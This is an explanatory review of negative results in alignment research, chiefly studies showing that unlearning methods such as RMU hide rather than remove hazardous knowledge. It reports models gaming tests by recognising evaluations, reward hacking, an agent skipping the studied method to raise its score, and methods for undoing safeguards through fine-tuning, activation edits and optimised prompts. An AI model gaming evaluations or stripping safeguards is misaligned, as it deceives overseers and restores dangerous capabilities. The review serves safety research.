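# Influential negative results in alignment research and what they changed

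## What is a negative result in alignment research, and when does it count as influential?

In alignment research, a negative result is a finding that a safety technique does not do what its proponents claimed, or does no better than a simpler alternative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as the propensity of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and alignment research is the field that tries to bring this about. Depending on the context, the intentions may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society. The concern is older than the field, and the history in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) begins in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure a machine's purpose is the one they really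 want.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawn up by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives the usual definition of alignment in its glossary and adds that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. Behaviour is what a test can observe, but several of the best-known failures involve models that behaved well in the test and differently elsewhere.

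### What a safety technique claims to do

Researchers often sort safety techniques into forward and backward alignment, terms that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) takes from Ji and colleagues (2023). Forward alignment is meant to make the model safe through training and design. Backward alignment uses monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls to limit the harm an imperfect model can do.

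A claim about a technique covers both its effect and the conditions under which the effect holds. Most problems come from the conditions, because authors often leave them unstated. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse questions about making nerve agents, and the chatbot refuses all 500 questions on a test list. This shows only that it refuses those 500 questions, but readers will tend to assume that it refuses such questions in any language, from any user, however patiently the user rephrases them.

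If a company has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, its safeguards must also withstand fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Anyone can download the model and fine-tune it. Businesses do this to adapt a general model to their own work, and an attacker can use the same procedure to train a safeguard away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, calls for methods that durably remove dangerous knowledge from openly released models, and for tests to confirm that nobody can easily restore that knowledge through retraining.

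### Proxy metrics, activations and baselines

Researchers can't measure whether a model is safe in every situation, so they use a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for what they care about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement by the Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, gives an example of a misleading proxy. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. This score overstated the model's alignment because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

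Anthropic's researchers worked around the problem by changing the model's activations. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes internally at one layer (one stage of its processing) for one piece of text. Some concepts correspond roughly to directions in these lists, so adding or subtracting a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, can strengthen or weaken a concept while the model runs. The researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested and repeated the evaluation. The rate of misaligned behaviour was then roughly 8%. The correction was only partial, so 8% is probably not the true rate either.

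The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which is about as little work as such methods take. Sparse autoencoders, a far more elaborate tool on which the field had spent considerable effort, did not beat this baseline, the simple existing method against which researchers compare a new one. Google DeepMind's team has turned the lesson into a working rule to try prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning first, and to design something new only once those baselines have failed.

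A small lead over a baseline may be luck. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite an analysis of Kaggle's public machine-learning competitions. In several of them, the winner's margin was smaller than the noise in the evaluation, so it did not show a real improvement.

Data are out of distribution when they are unlike the data a method was trained on. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically without announcing it. Testing the detector on those unannounced lies is an out-of-distribution test. Such tests often matter most for safety, because researchers worry most about future systems, and nobody has training data from them.

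### Three kinds of negative result

Karl and colleagues formally define a negative result for machine learning in general as one that gives no grounds for rejecting the null hypothesis. This hypothesis is usually that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. They distinguish new methods that fail to beat the state of the art from established methods that perform worse than expected, and they think papers about established methods are better regarded and published more often.

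Alignment research needs something wider, because the claim at stake is frequently not about predictive performance. A safeguard can outscore every rival and still give way to the first determined attacker. Negative results about safety techniques come in three kinds:

1. A stronger test breaks the technique. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that a method for protecting a model against bad lessons from later training did well on checks of what the model professed to believe, and then gave no protection.
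2. The technique loses to a simpler baseline, or only ties with it, as sparse autoencoders did against the steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.
3. The technique has no effect. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, found that reading arguments for both possible answers did not make human judges more accurate.

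Jose and Stastny's experiment on reward hacking shows how far a proxy can drift from its purpose. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score stands for. For example, a model might write a program that quits before the tests can run, so that no test fails. Earlier researchers had found that models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in unrelated ways, and even sabotage safety research. They had also found that describing hacking as acceptable in the training instructions prevents this wider misalignment, though the model still hacks.

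Jose and Stastny wanted to put that message into a model beforehand, so that it would survive training they did not control. They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws, and fine-tuned an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on them. The technique worked by three measures: the model described reward hacking favorably, kept to that view under hostile questioning and judged its own hacks more leniently.

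Next they trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by hacking, and scored its misalignment on three evaluations. Training runs that started from the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while runs without the documents or any other protection scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents were supposed to protect against misalignment but had increased it. Models that received the message in their instructions instead scored about as well as models that never learned to hack.

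Jose and Stastny tested one model and claim the result only for the scales they tried. In a control experiment, synthetic documents did steer what the model learned later. Those documents taught a new association (between reward hacking and certain ethical stances) and did not have to override an old one. The result is therefore evidence against only one use of synthetic documents.

Evidence of no effect needs a different kind of caution. Debate is a proposed method for getting reliable answers from unreliable AI systems, in which the systems argue for competing answers and a human judge decides. Parrish and colleagues had professional writers produce the arguments and counter-arguments, then gave sixteen judges hard multiple-choice questions about stories, with limited time to consult the text. Under the milder of two incentives to abstain when unsure, judges chose correctly 74.8% of the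 time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

Sixteen people are too few to rule out a small benefit from debate, and Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that debate may help elsewhere, for instance on highly technical tasks. Different kinds of negative result need different evidence. One working attack is enough to refute a claim that a defence stops all attacks, whereas the strength of a null result depends on its sample. When a method loses to a baseline, critics can also reply that the researchers tuned the baseline more carefully than the method.

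### Outcome rewards and agents that chase a score

Researchers have always had little career incentive to pursue negative results. Karl and colleagues argue that performance has become an easily measured proxy for a paper's worth. Researchers drop ideas that do not beat the state of the art, others then try the same ideas again, and the community behaves like a learning algorithm that gets no negative feedback.

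The comparison is becoming literal, because AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision) now do some of the research. Developers can train these agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on a checkable final score, not on how the agent did the work or explained it.

An agent might be trained to raise a small model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The existing method gets 70% of them right, and the agent earns one point for every percentage point above that. If it finds a method that reaches 74%, it earns 4 points. If it shows, carefully and correctly, that a popular method adds nothing, it earns 0, the same as doing nothing. If it finds the answers in a stray folder and copies them, it scores 100% and earns 30. After each attempt, training adjusts the agent's weights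 to make whatever earned the most more likely.

The agent in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) is trained with reinforcement learning to propose experiments on AI models. Running every experiment would cost too much, so the reward is the gain that a second model predicts from records of earlier experiments. The training procedure rescales and caps the rewards so that a few extreme predictions don't dominate. The predicted gain is still a proxy, and optimising too far against an imperfect reward model lowers true performance, according to the literature survey in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026).

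A score-guided agent is an agent told to improve a score during a task, whether or not it was trained on outcome rewards. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked this way. They received a research problem, a forum for sharing findings and a server that returned a score for each idea. They used the scores to decide what to try next, but were not trained on them. One copy nevertheless noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and it skipped the method under study. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entry.

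An agent can game a score without being trained on it. An instruction to pursue a score stops applying when the task ends, but training changes the agent's weights, so its effects carry over to later tasks. The behavior of agents that are only instructed to pursue a score is therefore indirect evidence about agents trained on outcomes, and it probably understates how strongly a trained agent would pursue the score.

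### The test of influence

A negative result counts as influential when a later paper, policy or team decision cites it as a reason for a change. It is not enough that the change came afterwards. If a laboratory drops a method a year after a critical paper and gives no reason, it may have done so for unrelated reasons, for example because the models changed or the method's only supporter left.

A Google DeepMind team's negative results on sparse autoencoders clearly pass the test. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and had predicted that detectors built with them would hold up better out of distribution. It reports that this was largely false, and results on tasks such as unlearning were similarly poor. The team then made the work a lower priority, citing these findings among other reasons, including doubt about what the field's usual measure of progress meant. A result can pass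 the test without being the only cause of a change. Its influence can also be modest. Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments to their debate experiment because an earlier study with a single round of arguments had found no benefit.

The test tends to undercount influence because companies seldom publish their reasons, so it will miss decisions that a negative result shaped in private. It also relies on stated reasons, which people sometimes tidy up after the fact. A result can pass the test and still be wrong, since a mistaken finding can redirect a field as easily as a sound one.

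### The three main cases

Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a weapon, while keeping the rest. Researchers showed that the targeted knowledge was often still recoverable. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Detectors built on those items did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations to detect one property. Defences against adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make a model go wrong, repeatedly failed once attackers knew the defence and designed their attack against it.

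## Does unlearning remove dangerous knowledge or only hide it?

Researchers first studied unlearning as a way to protect privacy. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that companies delete their personal data, but a company can't delete a person's data from a model's weights the way it deletes a row from a database. Safety researchers usually try to remove a whole field of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily.

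Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning as a remedy in *The WMDP Benchmark*, since a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that a model no longer has. Developers could also leave the dangerous text out of the training data, but for an existing model this means retraining from scratch.

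The argument for unlearning works only if it removes the knowledge from the weights. If it only makes the knowledge harder to reach, it is another kind of refusal, and attackers can look for a way around it too. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two cases, because the model gives wrong answers in both.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning needs two bodies of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set stands for everything it should keep. As in any fine-tuning, a program adjusts the weights step by step to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. In unlearning the loss has two parts:

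L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises as it gets worse on the retain set. The researcher chooses α to set the balance between them. If α is too small, the model also forgets things it should have kept, and if α is too large, it forgets very little. The simplest version, gradient difference, trains the model normally on the retain set and reverses the training on the forget set to increase its errors there.

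Li and colleagues developed a different version called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the model's activations instead of its answers. It starts from two copies of the model: a frozen one for reference, and one whose weights will change. Before training, the program draws a random vector u of length one and keeps it fixed throughout. It then feeds hazardous text to the changing copy and looks at the activation at one chosen layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). The forget loss is the average squared distance between that activation and a stretched version of the random vector:

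L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c × u‖²

Here M_updated(t) is the changing copy's activation for token t, and c is a number that makes the target large. For the retain loss, the program feeds harmless text to both copies and measures how far their activations have drifted apart:

L_retain = average over harmless tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

The method changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. After training, hazardous text produces large activations in an arbitrary direction, which the later layers cannot use. The model processes harmless text much as before. The objective does not measure whether a fact is still in the weights, so a model can satisfy it by learning to recognise hazardous text and disrupt its own processing of that text.

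For biology, the forget set consisted of scientific papers. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and cybersecurity texts as retain sets, but RMU worked better with ordinary Wikipedia text, because texts closer to the hazardous subject risked teaching the model what it had just unlearned. It is also hard to tell from the changed weights what RMU has done, which is one reason *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) tried sparse autoencoders for unlearning.

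### What RMU achieved on the WMDP benchmark

To measure the effect of unlearning, Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It first had 4,157 questions. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668, including 1,273 in the biology part, WMDP-Bio. Each question has four answer choices, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

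The benchmark tests dangerous knowledge indirectly, because publishing a list of truly dangerous facts would help attackers. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. The question writers also set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the more sensitive ones.

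RMU did well on this benchmark. On Zephyr-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion weights, it cut accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. None of the three rival methods did nearly as well. One of them, LLMU, left biology accuracy at 59.5% but lowered the MMLU score to 44.7%. RMU was less precise on neighbouring subjects, sharply reducing the model's scores in introductory virology and computer security.

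Li and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned models still held the knowledge in some hidden form. They trained linear probes on the models' activations to pick out the right answers, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask knowledge superficially. They then attacked a larger model, Yi-34B, with GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply. The attack succeeded within 50 steps on the original model. After RMU, the model was still producing gibberish at step 2,500, more than seven hours into the search.

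They were more guarded elsewhere in the same work, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. After applying an early version of the method to a model, they fine-tuned the model on cybersecurity text, and its performance on the cybersecurity questions came back. They did not regard this as a failure, because their threat model (the kind of attacker a safeguard is supposed to stop) was someone using a model through a company's service, and the company can apply unlearning as the last step before offering the model to users. For models with public weights, they wrote that malicious users could trivially put the information back.

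RMU's developers had already said that fine-tuning could undo it, but they had not shown how little fine-tuning it takes. The amount matters for their larger claim because a model that needs thousands of pages of training text to recover its knowledge of biology has plausibly relearned it, while one that needs only a handful probably never lost it.

### Five examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested this on the version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had released. They compared it with versions of the same model trained with two other methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a general-purpose unlearning method that trains a model away from particular answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of safety training that uses pairs of responses, and here it taught the model to prefer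 refusing hazardous questions to answering them correctly.

The untreated model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. RMU brought this down to 29.9%. Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned the RMU model on five examples from the forget set, and it scored 62.4%. The share of the lost accuracy that came back is the gain from fine-tuning divided by the loss from unlearning:

(62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 32.5 / 34.5, or about 94%

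For DPO, accuracy was 27.9% after unlearning and 57.3% after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning recovered 29.4 of the 36.5 points lost, or about 81%. Łucki and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which by definition does not overlap with the hazardous material.

| Treatment | WMDP-Bio after treatment | After five forget-set examples | Share of loss regained | After ten retain-set examples | Share of loss regained |
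|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 94% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 51% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (safety training) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 81% | 57.0% | 80% |

The five-example figures are the best results Łucki and colleagues obtained, so they show what a competent attacker can achieve, not what an average attempt would. Still, RMU was supposed to improve on safety training, and it held up less well on this test. NPO held up best, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. Using 1,000 retain-set examples completely reversed all three treatments.

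The DPO row also casts doubt on the benchmark. Nobody claims that training a model to refuse removes what it knows, yet the DPO model scored lower on WMDP-Bio than the RMU model did. The scoring method takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so the model can't refuse. A score close to 25% therefore can't show that the knowledge is gone.

Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge using three other methods: removing certain directions from the activations while the model ran, deleting a small fraction of the weights, and placing an optimised string of text before the questions. Against RMU, these methods brought accuracy back to between roughly 54% and 65%. They produced the string with the GCG attack, which had failed in RMU's original evaluation, after modifying it to account for RMU's mechanism.

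The forum post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* reports a similar experiment and attributes much of RMU's effect to noise that fills the model's activations when text looks hazardous. When the researchers removed the direction that carried this noise, the model became coherent again and recovered a large part of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it, so some of the effect is deeper. The noise also explains why linear probes performed poorly in the original evaluation. Probes read activations, so they find nothing when those are full of noise, even if the knowledge is still in the weights.

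### Facts the attacker has never seen

Recovery after a few examples suggests that unlearning only hid the knowledge, but there is no natural line between a model that remembers quickly and one that learns quickly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that doesn't need such a line.

They started from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the resulting weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, as they would have been if the other year were correct. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much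 knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

No one can directly compute how much knowledge remains in a large model after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They collected independent facts that the model knew and applied unlearning to all of them. They then split the facts at random into 628 for the attacker and 157 for the test, fine-tuned the model on the attacker's facts, and measured its accuracy on the test facts.

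The argument depends on the facts being independent. Knowing when the World Health Organization began, for example, doesn't tell you the date of the first Moon landing. If retraining a model on some dates also makes it get others right, the retraining can't have taught it those other dates, so they must have still been in its weights. Retraining probably helps because unlearning taught the model to get such questions wrong in general, and retraining on any part of the set reverses this for all of it. The argument fails if the facts overlap, because training on one question about a virus might teach the answer to another. Deeb and Roger therefore filtered WMDP for overlap before using it, and added a set of twentieth-century events with their years and a set of general-knowledge questions sorted into unrelated subjects.

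Deeb and Roger mainly used the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 and tried RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. When unlearning reduced general accuracy by no more than 5%, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy. Stronger unlearning did not help. In one series of RMU runs, they increased its strength until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and the model still recovered the supposedly forgotten dates.

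This 88% and the 94% above measure different things. Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so their ratio includes answers the model would have got right by guessing. The 94% is the share of lost accuracy that was regained. Suppose an original model scores 80% and unlearning lowers that to 25%, the score expected from guessing. If retraining raises it to 70.4%, the ratio is 70.4 / 80, or 88%, but the share of lost accuracy regained is 45.4 / 55, or about 83%. If retraining recovers nothing, the share is zero and the ratio is still about 31%. Calculated as a plain ratio, Łucki and colleagues' result for RMU would be 62.4 / 64.4, or 97%.

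Deeb and Roger checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was only hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned the birthdays by training only the second half. The first half therefore still held the knowledge. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the rest back up to 83%.

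The test can also favour unlearning. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a whole model on invented birthdays and then unlearned them, the ratio was still high for RMU, but it was under 35% for gradient difference and wrong-answer training, close to what guessing would produce. They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to erase than facts learned during the original training. Models learn dangerous biology during the original training, so an unlearning method that looks good on invented facts may do much worse on dangerous knowledge.

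### The objection that the tests teach the model

The most serious challenge to these findings came from Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, they argue that many tests that seem to show unlearning fails can't support that conclusion, because the test itself may put new information into the model. They do not claim that unlearning works.

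Their evidence about fine-tuning comes from TOFU, a widely used benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Feng and colleagues turned it into multiple-choice questions and gave them to Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known anything about these people. They fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose significantly. Facts about one invented author should not reveal facts about another, so the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. When an unlearned model recovers accuracy after fine-tuning, some of that recovery could also come from learning such patterns.

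They raise a similar worry about optimised strings of text. Łucki and colleagues used a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which could carry about 100 × log₂(32,000), or roughly 1,500 bits. Encoding the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits, so by this estimate the string could have contained the answers themselves.

But the calculation shows only how much information the string could hold. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on six questions, whose answers come to 12 bits, and then tested it on the whole set. Feng and colleagues support the worry with an experiment. They trained a small model until it had memorised the WMDP-Bio questions, optimised a string on it, and then placed the string in front of the questions for the original model, which had not had this training. The original model's accuracy rose from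 39.9% to 53.8%. Since this model had not unlearned anything either, part of the gain may come from the string helping it use what it already knew. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely much on this attack.

Feng and colleagues' other main objection is to how answers are scored. One WMDP-Bio question asks which animal model a study used to assess chronic kidney failure, and the options are pigs, goats, rats and mice. A tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, compare the probabilities it gives to the words, or let it write an answer freely. With the optimised string in place, the RMU model got 53.9% right by letter, but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues judged what it wrote. Fine-tuning attacks likewise restored accuracy more when answers were scored by letter than by the words, especially for NPO.

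An attacker wants an explanation, not the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so this objection is strong when the question is how dangerous a recovered model is in practice. But multiple-choice scores can also make unlearning look more successful than it is. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviewed twelve unlearning methods and found that this happens often, because the scores miss what the models write when they answer freely. In one of Feng and colleagues' own comparisons, a model unlearned with NPO was easier to steer into writing out the right answers than the model before unlearning.

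They recommend that anyone testing unlearning state how much information the test could inject and report results across several answer formats. They say their work covers only a few unlearning methods and academic benchmarks, which is enough to show that the flaws exist but not how much they distort any particular result.

### How well the earlier findings hold up

Deeb and Roger had anticipated part of the objection. They ran their retraining attack on a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones. Retraining on some of the birthdays therefore teaches a model almost nothing about the others, so the accuracy they recovered on this dataset after unlearning with RMU is hard to explain as new learning.

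This reassurance does not extend to all of Deeb and Roger's results. Every version of a model has seen the facts it learned in its original training, so nobody can run the same control for those facts. Deeb and Roger instead chose facts that looked independent, but the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark had looked independent too. For gradient difference and wrong-answer training, the knowledge did not come back on the dataset with the clean control, so the evidence that these two methods only hide knowledge comes from the datasets without one.

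Feng and colleagues say the five examples in Łucki and colleagues' experiment came from the retain set, but Łucki and colleagues' table lists them as coming from the forget set. Examples from the forget set could teach the model something relevant, so the five-example result is more open to the objection than Feng and colleagues allow. The ten retain-set examples are better evidence. They restored 92% of RMU's lost accuracy, and it is hard to see how ten harmless texts could teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. By contrast, the smallest amount of training in the TOFU experiment was 100 questions in the same format as the test.

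The best evidence that recovery methods don't simply reteach the knowledge comes from the method that involves no fine-tuning. When Łucki and colleagues removed the directions associated with RMU from the activations, the model scored 64.7% on WMDP, slightly above the original model. They needed examples of hazardous questions to find these directions, so the method does use some outside information, but removing one direction per layer is too blunt a change to plausibly teach detailed facts about virology. However, this result, like most of the WMDP figures in this debate, depends on scoring the model by the answer letter it picks.

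### Looking inside the models

Several studies from 2026 address the question by examining the model's internals or by using prompts that don't reveal the answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested a model that had been trained to unlearn facts about invented authors. The model often failed to name an author when asked who was born in a certain city on a certain date. But when researchers also supplied the opening of the answer, stopping just before the name, it completed the answer correctly about 90% of the time.

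This experiment addresses both of Feng and colleagues' objections. The added words repeat details already in the question, so they contain no new facts, and the model has to produce a name instead of choosing a letter. The researchers conclude that unlearning mostly suppressed the usual form of the answer and left the key fact largely in place. These authors were fictional, and fictional facts were the easier kind to erase in Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment, so a 90% leak is a poor result for the unlearning method.

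In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers gave a model the same text before and after unlearning, in five languages, and measured how closely the activations at each layer pointed in the same direction. The activations were almost identical in direction for the first two-thirds of the layers, with a somewhat larger difference for Chinese, and diverged only in the later layers. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model processes the sensitive content as before until shortly before the output. Similar activations don't prove that the model can still use a fact, but they make it unlikely that the fact was deleted. The pattern may not hold for every method, and RMU in particular disturbs earlier layers.

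If the late layers are the wrong place to intervene, intervening elsewhere might delete knowledge instead of hiding it. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) claims to have done this. Knowledge unlearned in one language often remains available in another. Changing the layers near the output did not fix this, and changing the layers near the input damaged the model's command of languages. The method therefore targets layers that represent content in much the same way whatever the language. Unlearning trained on three languages carried over to as many as twelve, and the paper describes the effect as removal rather than suppression, based on an analysis of the model's internals.

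This is the clearest counter-claim in the recent work, and it fits with the finding that ordinary unlearning acts too late in the model. But switching languages is only one way to reach hidden knowledge. RMU also passed its developers' checks of its internals but failed tests that other researchers devised later.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) suggests that hiding and removal may be stages of the same process. The researchers blended a model's weights from before and after unlearning in a series of steps, from close to the original to fully unlearned. Along this path, the model first stopped reproducing the target text word for word, and its ability to answer questions about the content declined only later. They call this pattern "first suppress, then unlearn". Weak unlearning would then produce a model that seems to have forgotten the content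 but still knows it. However, the blends are mixtures of two finished models, not snapshots taken during training. A model that can no longer answer may also recover the ability after fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger's strongest runs showed.

Ideally, researchers would compare an unlearned model with a copy trained from scratch without the forget set. This is too expensive for today's large language models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that researchers rely on proxy metrics instead, none of which verifies that a model's internal representations of the knowledge are gone.

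### What survives

The evidence that RMU mainly hides knowledge is strong. Training on ten unrelated examples undid the unlearning, and so did changing the model's activations without any training. In Deeb and Roger's controlled experiment, RMU failed to erase even invented birthdays. Some tests may teach the model the knowledge they are meant to detect, but this explains at most some of the results. Feng and colleagues' point about scoring casts more doubt on how much knowledge can be recovered than on whether any can, because it is still uncertain how well a restored RMU model could explain in its own words what it can again identify in multiple-choice questions.

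The finding is less secure for unlearning in general. NPO kept about half of its effect after five examples, gradient difference seems to have erased facts that fine-tuning had added, and even RMU has a deeper component that remains after the noise is gone. These results suggest partial removal, but most were obtained in easier conditions than a developer would face with dangerous biology.

Li and colleagues' narrower claim, about models that users can access only through a company's service, holds up better. These users can't edit activations or weights, and if they are allowed to fine-tune the model, the company can repeat the unlearning afterwards. This defence doesn't work once a developer publishes the weights.

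These studies also shifted the burden of proof to those who claim that unlearning removes knowledge. Previously, a low score on WMDP together with a failed probe looked like reasonable evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger caution that even a model that passes their test may still have the knowledge, for instance if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network. Although one successful recovery can show that the knowledge was there, a failed attempt may only mean that nobody has found the right method yet.

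## What replaced unlearning as a safeguard for models with public weights?

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can repeat the recovery experiments. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that downloaders can also switch off any filter the developer supplied with the model, and that nobody can monitor how they use it.

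A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights and people download them more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning expensive.

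### Putting a price on tampering

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to undo a safeguard built into a model's weights. Testers can fix the amount of fine-tuning, say 1,000 steps, and measure how much of the lost knowledge comes back. Or they can set a target, usually the performance of the same model without the safeguard, and count the steps or tokens an attacker needs to reach it. These counts are comparable only if testers attack every safeguard equally hard. A badly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can make a weak safeguard look strong.

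The case for such tests came directly from research on unlearning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested unlearning methods against five attacks that change only the model's input and six that change its weights or activations. Each method failed against at least one attack, and fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring the unlearned biological knowledge.

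The field still has no agreed way to test resistance to tampering. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred. Hossain and colleagues built a common set of tests and ran nine attacks on 21 open models. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and counted only attacks that left the model's general knowledge largely intact. Every model, including five versions with added defences, scored above 0.74 on a 0 to 1 scale of harmful compliance under the attack that worked best on it. These defences were meant to make models keep refusing harmful requests, so the result doesn't show how well a model resists if it never learned the dangerous material.

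### Leaving documents out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They intervened in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, because attackers could consistently undo safeguards added later within several hundred training steps. The evidence they cite includes the recovery experiments of Łucki and colleagues and of Deeb and Roger.

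Pretraining data contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check each one carefully. O'Brien and colleagues first had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 scientific papers in the WMDP biology forget set. A simple program then searched every document for these terms, and about 92% of documents passed without further review. A small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could review the rest and keep the harmless ones. This second stage used about 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

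O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total. This discarded much harmless text, but they saw no drop in performance on tests unrelated to biology.

Their evaluation also addresses some objections to multiple-choice scoring. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, while guessing scores 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models performed at chance on this test.

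O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as the best post-training defences the team tried, which were based on circuit breaking. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. The team then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. Fine-tuning on harmless text had revived the knowledge that RMU hid, so the unchanged scores are strong evidence that the filtered models lacked that knowledge.

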